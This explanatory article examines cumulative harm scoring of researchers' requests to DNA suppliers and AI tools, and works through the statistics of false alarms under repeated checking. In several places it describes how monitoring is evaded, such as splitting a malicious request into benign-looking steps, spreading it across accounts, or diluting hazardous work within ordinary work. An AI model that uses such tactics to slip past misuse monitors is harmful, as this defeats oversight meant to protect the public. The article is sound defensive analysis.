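# False alarms and thresholds when a researcher's whole record is scored for harm

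## What does it mean to score a researcher's whole record for harm?

Companies and institutions that supply research tools and materials often screen researchers' requests. A firm that makes synthetic DNA compares orders with the sequences of known pathogens. An AI developer runs classifiers, programs that sort text by its content, on requests about biology and chemistry. Most of this screening considers one proposal (a single experiment or request) at a time. To score a whole record, the screener keeps an ordered list of everything one researcher has proposed so far (the record) and computes from it a number meant to track the risk of serious harm. When the number reaches a set value, someone acts, usually by opening a review.

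The reason for the extra step is that a hazardous programme, a set of proposals that together serve a harmful end, can consist of steps that each pass review. Jason Gammack, an executive of a DNA-synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (2026) that AI may help someone divide a worrying design into components that look harmless when reviewed separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the same weakness in filters on AI models, where a user can split a malicious request into benign-looking substeps or spread it over several accounts. A screener that keeps a record of earlier requests has an advantage against at least the first of these tactics.

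A screener that remembers past proposals can also count harmless work against legitimate scientists, because their proposals draw signals too. A signal is a mark of concern that a screener puts on a single proposal. Someone who works on influenza vaccines, for example, will keep producing sequences that resemble influenza. A screener without memory judges each proposal separately, but one with memory can add up the signals, and a great many accumulate over a long career. There is little direct evidence on how such scores behave over years of real research, so much of the reasoning about them has to come from statistics and from fields such as medicine, which have a longer history of tracking people's records.

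### Who scores records, or proposes to

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a scheme for biological AI tools such as protein-design models. They borrow it from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify a customer's identity and then monitor their transactions. They argue that because current software cannot reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein is dangerous, the company hosting the tool should also ask who wants the sequence.

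The scheme has three tiers. In Tier I, a researcher applies through a home institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for the intended use. The host decides which institutions to trust and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists. In Tier II, output screening, software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a reviewer weighs any match against the researcher's declared purpose. A vaccine developer who generates influenza-like sequences can continue after review, but a user who generates the same sequences after claiming to be analysing mitochondrial genomes faces an escalated review.

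In Tier III, the host scores each user's record by tracking their activity over time, looking for repeated contact with flagged outputs, aggregate risk signals, unexpected access patterns and other departures from the stated research goals. When the accumulated signals reach a threshold, a person reviews the case. Feldman and colleagues insist that software should not suspend or revoke access on its own.

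The proposal is much less definite about the score itself. It says that thresholds need empirical tuning to balance false positives against sensitivity, and it leaves review timelines and appeals to whoever runs the system. It does not specify how much each signal weighs, whether old signals expire, or whether a long clean stretch counts in the researcher's favour. These choices largely determine what happens to someone who uses the tool honestly for fifteen years. A false alarm could do more harm because the proposal also includes a registry through which hosts would share the names of users they have excluded. The registry would stop a banned user from simply moving to another platform, but it would also carry one host's mistake to all the others.

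OpenAI publishes a practice roughly like this. According to *Safety checks*, its guide for companies that build on its models, OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly hits high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. Companies can attach a stable identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the others. Current grounds for blocking an identifier include risky or suspicious biology and chemistry. The guide gives no figure for "repeatedly", and OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block stays in place. OpenAI has a special access programme for life scientists whose work needs fewer restrictions.

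OpenAI account holders have more recourse. In *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals mainly with violence, OpenAI says that it reviews flagged activity in context because automated systems can pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and that users can appeal. But *Transparency and content moderation* lists "past or repeat violations" among the factors OpenAI weighs, and OpenAI's help pages list repeated misuse as a reason for closing an account permanently.

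It is harder to tell how common this is across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring users' interaction patterns over time as a safeguard in one or more, but not all, of its members' safety frameworks. The Forum says such monitoring can identify someone who is systematically gathering what a bioweapon would require, even if no single prompt triggers a filter. It also acknowledges that developers find it hard to define an abusive pattern without invading privacy or flagging benign research.

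DNA suppliers face a more physical version of this problem, since a customer may be able to join short fragments into a longer sequence. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) therefore encourages providers to screen all the sequences a customer orders and to consider what multiple orders over time could be assembled into. If the pieces match a sequence of concern and have the overlaps needed to join them, the provider should treat the orders as containing that sequence and check that the customer is legitimate. Evidence of legitimacy includes institutional affiliation, publications, grant numbers and a research plan. ASPR also recommends that providers keep documentation of every hit, including those on orders they judged acceptable, for at least three years and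 preferably eight.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), tells providers to consult a customer's earlier screening information when the customer orders again, and to have the customer update it at least every 18 months. The guidance lists purchases in quantities or combinations uncommon for research, without a plausible reason, as a sign of a suspicious transaction. In both governments' view, industry and researchers still have to develop ways to detect sequences split among several suppliers or over a long period. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a report on how to carry out such screening, recommends a database that logs order information, partly to help detect suspicious orders split across providers.

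Much of this has been voluntary, and Gammack calls the industry's shared protocol largely an honour system. In June 2026 an *Open Letter* from life scientists, security experts and former White House officials, carried by GEN (2026), called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), suppliers that want to sell to federally funded life scientists will have to verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers.

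Under these rules, DNA suppliers keep a file that a reviewer can consult, but turning that file into a score would be a large step. OpenAI comes closer by tracking repeated threshold hits, but the escalation it describes runs over about a week. Keeping a score on one scientist for a decade is still mostly a proposal.

### Three questions behind one number

A researcher's harm score can mean several different things, and people can easily build it for one purpose and then interpret it as if it served another.

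A reviewer may use the record as context for judging *whether the next proposal is harmful*, for example by reading an influenza-like sequence in light of a declared vaccine project. The natural response is to allow, change or refuse that one proposal. Bayesian guardrails address this kind of question by estimating the probability of harm before each action an AI system takes.

*Whether the researcher is running a hazardous programme* is a separate question about the whole set of proposals. The answer is fixed from the start, and the record only provides evidence about it. A score for this purpose should be able to fall as well as rise, because a long run of unremarkable work is evidence against a hazardous programme. If the score rises far enough, it makes sense to look into the researcher's work as a whole.

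Finally, one can ask *how much expected harm the record has added up to*, where expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. This total never falls. Suppose each proposal carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious laboratory accident. A researcher who makes 200 proposals a year for 20 years makes 4,000, and the chance of at least one accident is about 0.4%, even if everyone involved means well. A regulator could reasonably cap such a total (a risk budget), but reaching the cap would not be evidence about the researcher's honesty.

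The distinction matters for a design like Tier III. A plain tally of signals can only go up, like the running total of expected harm, but reviewers would naturally read a high tally as evidence of a hazardous programme. The two readings may not differ much for a newcomer, but they differ more as the record grows.

### A running example

A small numerical example makes the terms exact. It is illustrative: the figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody measured them.

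| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposals per researcher per year | 200 |
| Chance that a legitimate proposal draws a signal | 1% |
| Chance that a proposal in a hazardous programme draws a signal | 4% |
| Researchers who run a hazardous programme | 1 in 10,000 |
| Effect of a signal | odds × 4 (log score +1.386) |
| Effect of no signal | odds × 0.970 (log score −0.031) |

The 1% is the baseline signal rate, which is how often legitimate work in a given field draws a signal. The 1 in 10,000 is the base rate, the share of researchers who run a hazardous programme.

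The last two rows are calculated from the others using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under a hazardous programme than under legitimate work. For a signal, it is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. For a proposal that draws no signal, it is 96% divided by 99%, or 0.970. Likelihood ratios multiply from one proposal to the next, as long as the signals are independent. Because sums are easier to follow than products, statisticians usually add the natural logarithms of the ratios instead, and the running sum is the log score. A signal raises the score a lot, and each proposal without one lowers it slightly.

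To get from evidence to a probability one needs Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher with no record submits a first proposal, and it draws a signal. The prior odds of a hazardous programme are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9,999, or a probability of 4 in 10,003 (about 0.04%). This is the posterior harm probability, which is the probability of a hazardous programme given both the base rate and the record. It is about four times the prior probability, but the researcher is still almost certainly innocent.

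Counting the signals gives the same answer. In a year, 10,000 researchers make two million proposals. On average, the 9,999 legitimate researchers draw 19,998 signals and the one hazardous researcher draws 8, so 8 of the 20,006 signals, or 0.04%, come from the hazardous researcher. A screener that refused every signalled proposal and kept no record of past signals would turn away about 20,000 legitimate proposals a year and let through 192 of the hazardous programme's 200 proposals.

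The whole record is more informative. After a year with 8 signals and 192 quiet proposals, the log score is about 5.18, a likelihood ratio of 178. After a typical legitimate year, with 2 signals and 198 quiet proposals, it is about −3.32, a ratio of 0.036. But the base rate is so low that the posterior probability of harm for the record with 8 signals is still only about 1.7%, or 1 in 57. For the record with 2 signals, it falls to roughly 1 in 277,000.

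Whether 1 in 57 is enough to act on depends on the action. A threshold is the score at which an institution takes a stated step. An institution might reasonably set a low threshold for quietly reviewing a file and a much higher one for suspension. A false alarm occurs when a legitimate researcher's record crosses a threshold. The figures of 2 and 8 are averages, and some honest researchers will have unlucky years.

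The example makes the screener's task easier than it would be in practice. It assumes that the screener knows both signal rates exactly and that everyone's legitimate work draws signals at the same 1%, though a virologist's would probably draw more. It also assumes that a malicious researcher works only on the hazardous programme. Suppose instead that only 20 of the 200 proposals belong to it and the rest are ordinary science. The expected number of signals is then 0.8 from the programme and 1.8 from the rest, or 2.6 in all, against 2 for an honest colleague, so one year's record is hardly enough to tell the two researchers apart. Feldman and colleagues concede that their own scheme has much the same weakness, since an insider with a genuine affiliation who probes slowly and carefully remains hard to detect.

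## Why does a legitimate record look worse the longer it gets?

Suppose an honest researcher works as in the running example for twenty years, making 200 proposals a year, of which one in a hundred draws a signal. A screener who wants one number for the record has to choose how to total it, and most of the obvious totals are higher in year twenty than in year one, even though neither the researcher nor the work has changed. The table gives the totals after half a year, five years and twenty years.

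| How the screener totals the record | 100 proposals | 1,000 proposals | 4,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one signal | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more signals | under 0.1% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| Chance that the highest risk score so far is one that only 1 in 1,000 legitimate proposals reaches | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| Chance of holding at least two of four hazardous components | 51% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
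| Chance of at least one serious harm | 1% | 9.5% | 33% |
| Expected signals per 100 proposals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected log score | −1.7 | −16.6 | −66.4 |

The row on components assumes each component appears in 0.5% of proposals, and the row on harm assumes a risk of 1 in 10,000 per proposal. All the rows treat proposals as independent. These are again round numbers for illustration.

### Signals, counts and peaks

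The strictest rule raises an alarm as soon as a record contains one signal. If each of an honest researcher's proposals has a 99% chance of producing no signal, the chance that *n* proposals in a row produce none is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 proposals and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The rule therefore flags 63% of honest researchers in their first half-year and practically all of them within five years.

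The alarm also loses its value as evidence as the record grows. A hazardous researcher, whose proposals draw signals 4% of the time, has a 98% chance of at least one signal in the first 100 proposals. That is about 1.5 times the chance for an honest researcher. After 1,000 proposals, nearly everyone of either kind has at least one signal on file, so the ratio is almost exactly 1.

Malpractice claims against physicians are a real example of this effect. *Malpractice Risk According to Physician Specialty* (Jena, Seabury and colleagues, 2011) analysed a large American insurer's claims records for 40,916 physicians between 1991 and 2005. In an average year, 7.4% of physicians faced a claim, ranging from 2.6% in psychiatry to 19.1% in neurosurgery, and 78% of claims led to no payment. The paper projected that by the age of 65, 75% of physicians in low-risk specialties and 99% in high-risk ones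 would have faced at least one claim. For claims that led to a payment, the projections were 19% and 71%.

These career figures are projections from annual rates, because the insurer covered the average physician for well under a decade. Some claims reflect real errors. But a hospital that treated any past claim as a sign that a doctor is dangerous would suspect almost every neurosurgeon close to retirement.

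Raising the limit to ten signals postpones false alarms but doesn't prevent them. An honest researcher has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing ten signals in the first year. But honest researchers take five years on average to collect ten, and 54% of them have done so by proposal 1,000. With a limit of 40 signals, about half of honest researchers reach it by the end of a twenty-year career.

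A fixed count doesn't account for the number of proposals that produced the signals. A hazardous researcher averages ten signals in 250 proposals, and such a record is about 650 times more probable under a hazardous programme than under legitimate work. If the same ten signals are spread over 1,000 proposals, the record is about 16 million times more probable under legitimate work than under a hazardous programme.

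Some screeners give each proposal a graded risk score instead of a yes-or-no signal, and one simple summary of the record is the highest score so far. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), which presents a method for detecting attacks spread over several turns of a chatbot conversation, treats this peak as a lower bound on the risk of the whole conversation. That is reasonable for a few turns, but over a career the peak can rise and never fall. After *n* proposals, it will typically be near the score that only one in *n* legitimate proposals exceeds, much as a weather station's record temperature tends to be higher the longer the station has run. If the screener greatly overestimates the risk of one proposal in year two, that error can still determine the researcher's score in year twenty.

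### Components and harms

A screener can keep an inventory of what the researcher has obtained instead of counting signals. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes this for users of AI systems. Experts first break an attack into the components it requires. Software then checks which of these the AI system produced in each session and adds them to a list for that user. Components never leave the list, and the alarm goes off when the list covers a set fraction of what any one attack requires.

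An inventory has a clear advantage over a tally because it counts a component only once, even if a user obtains it fifty times. Isak and Dressman's further claim that benign sessions add nothing to the list is true only if those sessions never produce a component. In their example, a phishing attack requires an email template, hosting instructions and a form that captures login details. A web developer could easily ask for all three in ordinary work.

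To see how fast this matters, take an attack with four components, each of which turns up independently in 0.5% of benign sessions, and an alarm that goes off at two. After *n* sessions, the chance that an honest user holds any particular component is

q = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

and the chance of holding at least two of the four is

1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³.

Between 10 and 300 sessions, q, the chance that a given component has appeared in an honest user's record, rises from 4.9% to 78%, and the chance of an alarm rises from about 1.3% to 96%. Requiring all four components helps for a while, but 37% of honest users have the full set after 300 sessions, and 97% have it after 1,000. Checking for more attacks also makes false alarms more likely. With ten such attacks that share no components, the chance of a false alarm is already about 13% after 10 sessions.

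The independence assumption spreads these alarms evenly across users, but in real work they would be concentrated in some users' records. A web developer who asks for a login form will probably also ask for an email template, while a novelist may never ask for either. Some honest users would therefore likely reach the threshold much sooner than the formula implies, and others would not reach it at all.

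The chance of at least one harm grows in a similar way. If *pᵢ* is the chance that proposal *i* causes a serious harm, and the harms are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With every *p* equal to 1 in 10,000, this comes to 9.5% after 1,000 proposals, slightly less than the 10% from adding the probabilities. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the true risk of a routine experiment is one in a million but the screening software never reports a risk below 1 in 10,000, the calculated total after 1,000 experiments will still be 9.5%, when it should be 0.1%.

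Using this formula for intent is a more basic mistake. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 proposals, and for each one a screener correctly reports a 1 in 10,000 chance that the researcher is running a hazardous programme. Combining those numbers as if they were accident risks again gives 9.5%. But all 1,000 are estimates of the same probability, so if the proposals provide no further evidence, the chance is still 1 in 10,000.

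### Averages

An honest researcher's expected signal rate is 1% at any career length, so averaging doesn't penalize a long record, but it also ignores persistence. Corll proves this for the simplest case: if every turn of a conversation receives the same score, any weighted average of the turns equals that score, however many turns there are. An attacker who keeps trying for twenty turns therefore gets the same score as someone who produces a single suspicious turn. If that score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, the attacker can continue indefinitely without reaching the threshold.

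Isak and Dressman make the related objection that averaging lets a large amount of innocuous activity dilute the rare suspicious item. A long career makes the dilution severe. A researcher who works honestly for ten years might draw 20 signals on 2,000 proposals, then spend a year entirely on a hazardous programme and draw 8 signals on 200. The average rises from 1% to 1.27%, which is well within the ordinary variation between honest researchers with records of that length. A newcomer with the same hazardous year would have an average of 4%.

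Corll's own formula starts from the peak and adds two main bonuses, one for the share of turns that match a suspicious pattern and one for each additional kind of pattern. The share does not grow just because the record does, but the peak and the number of kinds can rise but never fall. With Corll's default settings, a user who has ever matched three kinds of pattern, the strongest with a weight of 0.5, scores at least 0.80 against a threshold of 0.70, whether the matches occurred within four turns or four thousand. This matters less in single conversations, for which Corll designed the formula, but over a whole career scores would drift upward in a way that an average avoids.

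### Checking the record again and again

Another weakness of averages is that they fluctuate widely when the record is short. In the running example, the log score turns positive when signals exceed about 2.2% of proposals, so a screener might choose that rate as a threshold. An honest researcher who draws a single signal anywhere in the first 45 proposals crosses it immediately, and 36% of honest researchers do. Most of them would drop back below the threshold as their records grew, but an alarm that goes off at the first crossing would already have flagged them.

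Statisticians met this problem in medical trials, where investigators want to look at the results as they come in. A significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time if investigators apply it once. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often false positives occur if investigators repeat the test as the data accumulate and stop at the first significant result. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints some of their figures for up to 100 tests. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the same rates for measurements that follow a bell curve and continues the series beyond 100.

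| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false positive, bell-curve data | Chance of a false positive, yes-or-no data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |
| No limit | 100% | not given |

The yes-or-no figures are closer in form to signals on proposals. They start low because a few yes-or-no results cannot be very surprising. If both answers are equally likely, even five identical answers in a row are not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Statistics in Seattle's blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduces this part of the 1969 work by simulation and also finds about 23% after 100 observations, and 26% after 150.

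Ten *independent* tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. The actual figure of 19% is lower because, as Ludbrook explains, successive looks are correlated, with each one reusing all the earlier data. Correlation slows the growth of the false positive rate but doesn't stop it. If every look uses the same significance level, chance fluctuations in the running total will eventually cross the threshold. Pocock remarks that with enough repeated testing an investigator can become increasingly sure of declaring a difference "whether one is really present or not".

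This affects even fairly careful scoring. Suppose an institution compares each researcher once a year with honest colleagues who have made the same number of proposals, and opens a review if the researcher's signal count is in the top 5%. On any one date the rule flags 5% of honest researchers, regardless of how long they have worked there. Over 20 annual comparisons, however, it would flag about a quarter of them at least once, if the bell-curve figures carry over. They apply only approximately, because the 1969 tests count both unusually high and unusually low results, while a safety reviewer cares only about too many signals.

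The classic remedy is to make each test stricter. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount McPherson's explanation that, with ten looks, a level of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. For 20 looks, Pocock puts the necessary level at 0.75%. But the investigator has to decide the number of looks in advance, which is feasible for a trial with a planned end and much harder for a researcher who may stay for three years or thirty.

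### Accumulated harm and accumulated evidence

The growth in signal counts, peaks and repeated tests is an artefact of the record's length. A researcher with 4,000 proposals has had 4,000 chances to draw a signal, so a high total mostly reflects the number of proposals. An otherwise identical newcomer will have the same total in twenty years.

An inventory or a total of expected harm can grow for a better reason. Someone who obtained four hazardous components over ten years may well still have all four, and an honest purpose does not make them less useful to a thief. Likewise, small accident risks really do add up over a career. An institution may have good grounds to respond with secure storage, a safer protocol or a risk budget. If the budget is 5% and each experiment carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, an honest researcher reaches it at proposal 513, midway through the third year, and so does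 every colleague who does equally risky work. (Whether the allowance should ever refill is a separate question.)

None of this shows ill intent. Isak and Dressman say they want to know whether a user *has* the parts of something harmful, not whether the user *wants* to do harm, and they recommend keeping the two signals separate. The four-component example shows why this is sensible. Only 1.3% of honest users hold two components after 10 sessions. If every hazardous user held two by then, finding two would multiply the odds of a hazardous programme by about 75. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives a probability of roughly 0.7%. After 300 sessions, 96% of honest users hold two components, so the same capability can multiply the odds by at most 1.04 and is almost no evidence about the person.

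Evidence of harmful intent can fall even as the chance of harm rises. Over the same 1,000 proposals that bring the chance of an accident to 9.5%, an honest researcher's log score typically falls to about −16.6, which is overwhelming evidence against a hazardous programme if the assumed signal rates are right. A likelihood ratio is also more reliable under repeated checking. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* explains that when there is nothing to find, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often it is checked.

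## How can a test watch a growing record without its false alarms adding up?

A likelihood ratio tolerates repeated checking because honest work steadily pushes it down. With the signal rates of the running example, an honest researcher's log score changes on average per proposal by

0.01 × 1.386 − 0.99 × 0.0308 = −0.0166.

In a hazardous programme, where 4% of proposals draw a signal, the same sum gives +0.0259. Several years of honest work lower the score so far that only an extraordinary run of bad luck could bring it back up to an alarm threshold. Sequential tests use this downward drift to cap the chance of a false alarm over the whole record.

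### Wald's test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The screener starts the log score at zero and adds each proposal's log likelihood ratio as it arrives. The screener stops when the total reaches an upper boundary, concluding that the programme is hazardous, or a lower boundary, concluding that the work is legitimate. Until then, the screener waits for the next proposal.

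The boundaries follow from two error rates that the screener chooses in advance. Let α be the chance of raising an alarm on an honest researcher and β the chance of clearing a hazardous one. Let A be the likelihood ratio at the upper boundary. Every record that ends there is at least A times as probable under a hazardous programme as under legitimate work. Adding up all such records, the chance that a hazardous programme ends at the upper boundary (1 − β) must be at least A times the chance that an honest record does (α):

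1 − β ≥ A × α, so A ≤ (1 − β)/α.

The same argument at the lower boundary, B, gives

β ≤ B × (1 − α), so B ≥ β/(1 − α).

People usually treat both as equalities, as if the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary. With α at 0.1% and β at 10%, the boundaries are then ratios of 900 and about 0.1, or log scores of 6.80 and −2.30. On average, the test needs about 138 proposals to reach a verdict on an honest researcher and about 227 on a hazardous one.

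The ratio usually jumps past the boundary instead of landing on it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, warn that because of this overshoot, the approximate boundaries do not guarantee the two chosen error rates. The discrepancy is minor here, since the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 1 in 900, or 0.11%.

The lower boundary is a bigger problem for a research record. A researcher who draws no signals reaches it after 75 proposals, or about four and a half months. Someone planning a hazardous programme could do routine work until the test cleared them and then begin. The institution could start a new test after each clearance, but a 20-year honest career would then contain about 29 tests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The false alarms would again add up, flagging about 2.9% of honest researchers.

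### A cap that holds at any length

Alternatively, the screener can drop the lower boundary. It then never clears anyone, and raises an alarm only if the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α. For α = 0.1%, that is a ratio of 1,000, or a log score of 6.91.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, implies that if the screener describes legitimate work correctly, the chance that an honest researcher's likelihood ratio *ever* reaches 1/*a* is at most *a*, however long the record grows. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain results of this kind through gambling in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, and the proof requires little more than the idea of a fair bet.

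Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each proposal in turn. A signal multiplies the gambler's money by 4, and a proposal without a signal multiplies it by 0.970. The gambler's money is therefore always equal to the likelihood ratio. If the researcher is honest, the expected multiplier is

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.970 = 1,

so the game is fair.

Now suppose the gambler quits on reaching $1,000. Nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit, so after any number of proposals the gambler's expected holding is still $1. Since the gambler never holds a negative amount, the cases that have reached at least $1,000 contribute at most $1 to that expectation. They also contribute at least $1,000 times their probability, so their probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The same limit applies to a year's work and a whole career because it doesn't depend on the number of proposals.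 More generally, the probability of ever reaching 1/a dollars is at most a.

The true figure in the example is lower, about 0.06%, because an honest researcher's score usually overshoots the boundary if it reaches it. About six in 10,000 honest researchers would ever trigger an alarm.

Unlike a fixed limit, the number of signals this rule requires for an alarm grows with the record. The sixth signal triggers an alarm only if it arrives within the first 51 proposals, the tenth only within the first 236, and the twentieth only within the first 696. By proposal 4,000, an alarm would take 92 signals, while an honest researcher would average 40.

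The likelihood ratio also changes when false alarms happen. Roughly four in five of all the false alarms it will ever raise come within the first 400 proposals, because after that an honest researcher's score has usually fallen too low to reach the alarm threshold.

### How long detection takes

The cost of such a strict cap is delay. If every proposal belongs to a hazardous programme, the log score rises by 0.0259 per proposal on average, so it takes about

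6.91 / 0.0259 ≈ 267 proposals

to reach the boundary. That is 16 months of work at 200 proposals a year. Allowing for overshoot, the average is closer to 286. The variation around it is large: the test catches about 37% of such researchers within their first year and roughly 80% within two. A programme that needs only 200 proposals would usually finish before the alarm.

A different test cannot do much better with the same signals. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) gives a lower bound for tests that cap false alarms at α and eventually catch every hazardous programme. Their expected delay is at least log(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the signals differ between the two kinds of work. In the example, this divergence is the average rise of 0.0259, so the bound is the same 267 proposals.

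Loosening the cap on false alarms from 0.1% to 1% shortens the average delay by only 89 proposals. A better screener shortens it much more, as the table shows. All the figures use the boundary of 1,000 and ignore overshoot.

| Situation | Average proposals to an alarm | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal is hazardous, from the first day | 267 | 1.3 |
| The same, but hazardous proposals draw signals 10% of the time | 48 | 0.2 |
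| Every proposal is hazardous, after ten typical honest years | 1,548 | 7.7 |
| One proposal in ten is hazardous, and the screener tests for exactly that mixture | 16,634 | 83 |

The ten honest years cause such a delay because they lower the score to about −33, and the hazardous work has to reverse that whole drop first. The earlier good record therefore helps a researcher who turns to harmful work late in a career, or a thief who takes over an honest researcher's account. The usual remedy is a CUSUM chart, which stops the score from falling below a floor but no longer caps the lifetime chance of a false alarm.

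Dilution is harder to fix. If one proposal in ten is hazardous, the overall signal rate is 1.3%. The score of a test tuned to a signal rate of 4% then falls by an average of 0.012 per proposal, and the researcher has less than a 1% chance of ever triggering an alarm. The score rises on average only when hazardous proposals make up more than about 39% of the record.

A screener can test for several patterns at once by dividing the gambler's initial dollar among them, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. For example, 50 cents could go on a signal rate of 4% and 50 cents on a rate of 1.3%. The combined game is still fair, so the cap on false alarms still holds. Halving the stake on the 4% rate lowers its logarithm by 0.69, so the test needs about 27 more proposals to catch a full-time programme. The test still needs decades to catch the diluted programme, because a rate of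 1.3% is so close to the honest 1%.

### When legitimate work has no single description

So far we have assumed the screener knows that honest work draws signals exactly 1% of the time. A real institution has virologists, chemists and software engineers, and its screener can at best list several plausible descriptions of legitimate work. The screener therefore needs a score that limits false alarms under all of those descriptions.

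An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under every legitimate description on the list, no matter when the screener stops. Ramdas and colleagues picture many gamblers, each betting against a different legitimate description of the same record. The screener looks only at the poorest gambler. If that gambler has $1,000, the one betting against the true description has at least that much, which is unlikely for an honest researcher by Ville's inequality.

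*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) gives a simple way to build such a test. In the basic version, the statistician splits the data in half and uses one half to choose an alternative hypothesis. The statistician then divides the probability of the other half under that hypothesis by its highest probability under any legitimate explanation.

The screener need not hold back half the data when the record is growing. Before each proposal arrives, the screener uses only the earlier proposals to predict it, assuming the programme is hazardous. The numerator of the ratio is the product of the probabilities these predictions gave to what actually happened. The denominator is the probability of the whole record so far under the legitimate description on the list that makes it most probable. The screener searches the list again after each new proposal.

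The proof adds one step to Ville's. Whichever legitimate description is true, the best-fitting one makes the record at least as probable as the true one does. Dividing by the best fit's probability therefore gives a number no larger than the likelihood ratio against the truth. That ratio is the money of a gambler in a fair game, so the smaller number can reach 1,000 only if the gambler's money does too.

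In the running example, suppose the institution knows only that honest signal rates lie between 0 and 2%. A year with 2 signals in 200 proposals best fits a rate of 1%, so the likelihood ratio is still 0.036. A year with 8 signals best fits 2%, the top of the range. Its ratio drops from 178 to 4.9 because the screener now has to allow for the possibility that this researcher's honest work draws more signals. A full-time hazardous programme would need about 871 proposals, or more than four years, to trigger an alarm, compared with 267 proposals when the honest rate was known.

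A longer list of innocent explanations protects more honest researchers, but also more hazardous ones. If the institution accepted that some honest work draws signals 4% of the time, the ratio for a hazardous rate of 4% could never rise above 1, so the test could never catch a hazardous programme with that rate from signal counts alone.

Universal inference also loses efficiency. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities*, put the loss at a factor of about 2 to 4 in standard problems where the ordinary likelihood-ratio test also works. A screener can sometimes avoid this loss. When every legitimate rate lies below a known limit, as here, Ramdas and colleagues recommend dividing by the probability at that limit throughout. Universal inference is more useful when the list has no single worst case, such as when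 different fields draw different kinds of signal.

### What the guarantee assumes

The false-alarm cap depends on a correct description of legitimate behaviour *given the past*. At every point in the record, the screener must know how probable each possible next proposal would be if the researcher were honest, given everything they have done so far. With an e-process, at least one description on the list must be correct.

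This does not require proposals to be independent. Suppose an honest vaccine researcher has just proposed an influenza-like sequence, and there is now a 30% chance that the next proposal draws a signal too. A screener who still assumes 1% is offering the gambler an expected multiplier of

0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.970 = 1.88,

which is far from a fair game. A run of such bets can take an honest researcher past the boundary. If the screener instead uses 30% for legitimate work at that point, the game is fair again and the cap holds, even though the signals come in clusters.

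Many statistical guarantees assume that the order of the data doesn't matter. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this is hard to justify for a history of AI use, because people choose their next prompt in light of the last answer, and tools and model updates change the responses. Xie therefore recommends modelling each response by its distribution given everything that came before.

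The description of *hazardous* work can be wrong without raising an honest researcher's chance of a false alarm above the cap. Any guess about what a malicious researcher would propose still gives a fair bet, as long as the screener makes it before seeing the proposal and its probabilities add up to 1. A poor guess delays or prevents detection. The cap also doesn't depend on the base rate of malicious researchers.

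A guess that assigns zero probability to something a hazardous researcher might do is especially dangerous for detection. A single instance of that behavior sets the likelihood ratio to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". For example, a screener who assumed that no malicious researcher would ever run a routine safety test could never afterwards flag anyone who ran one.

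### Trials on AI systems

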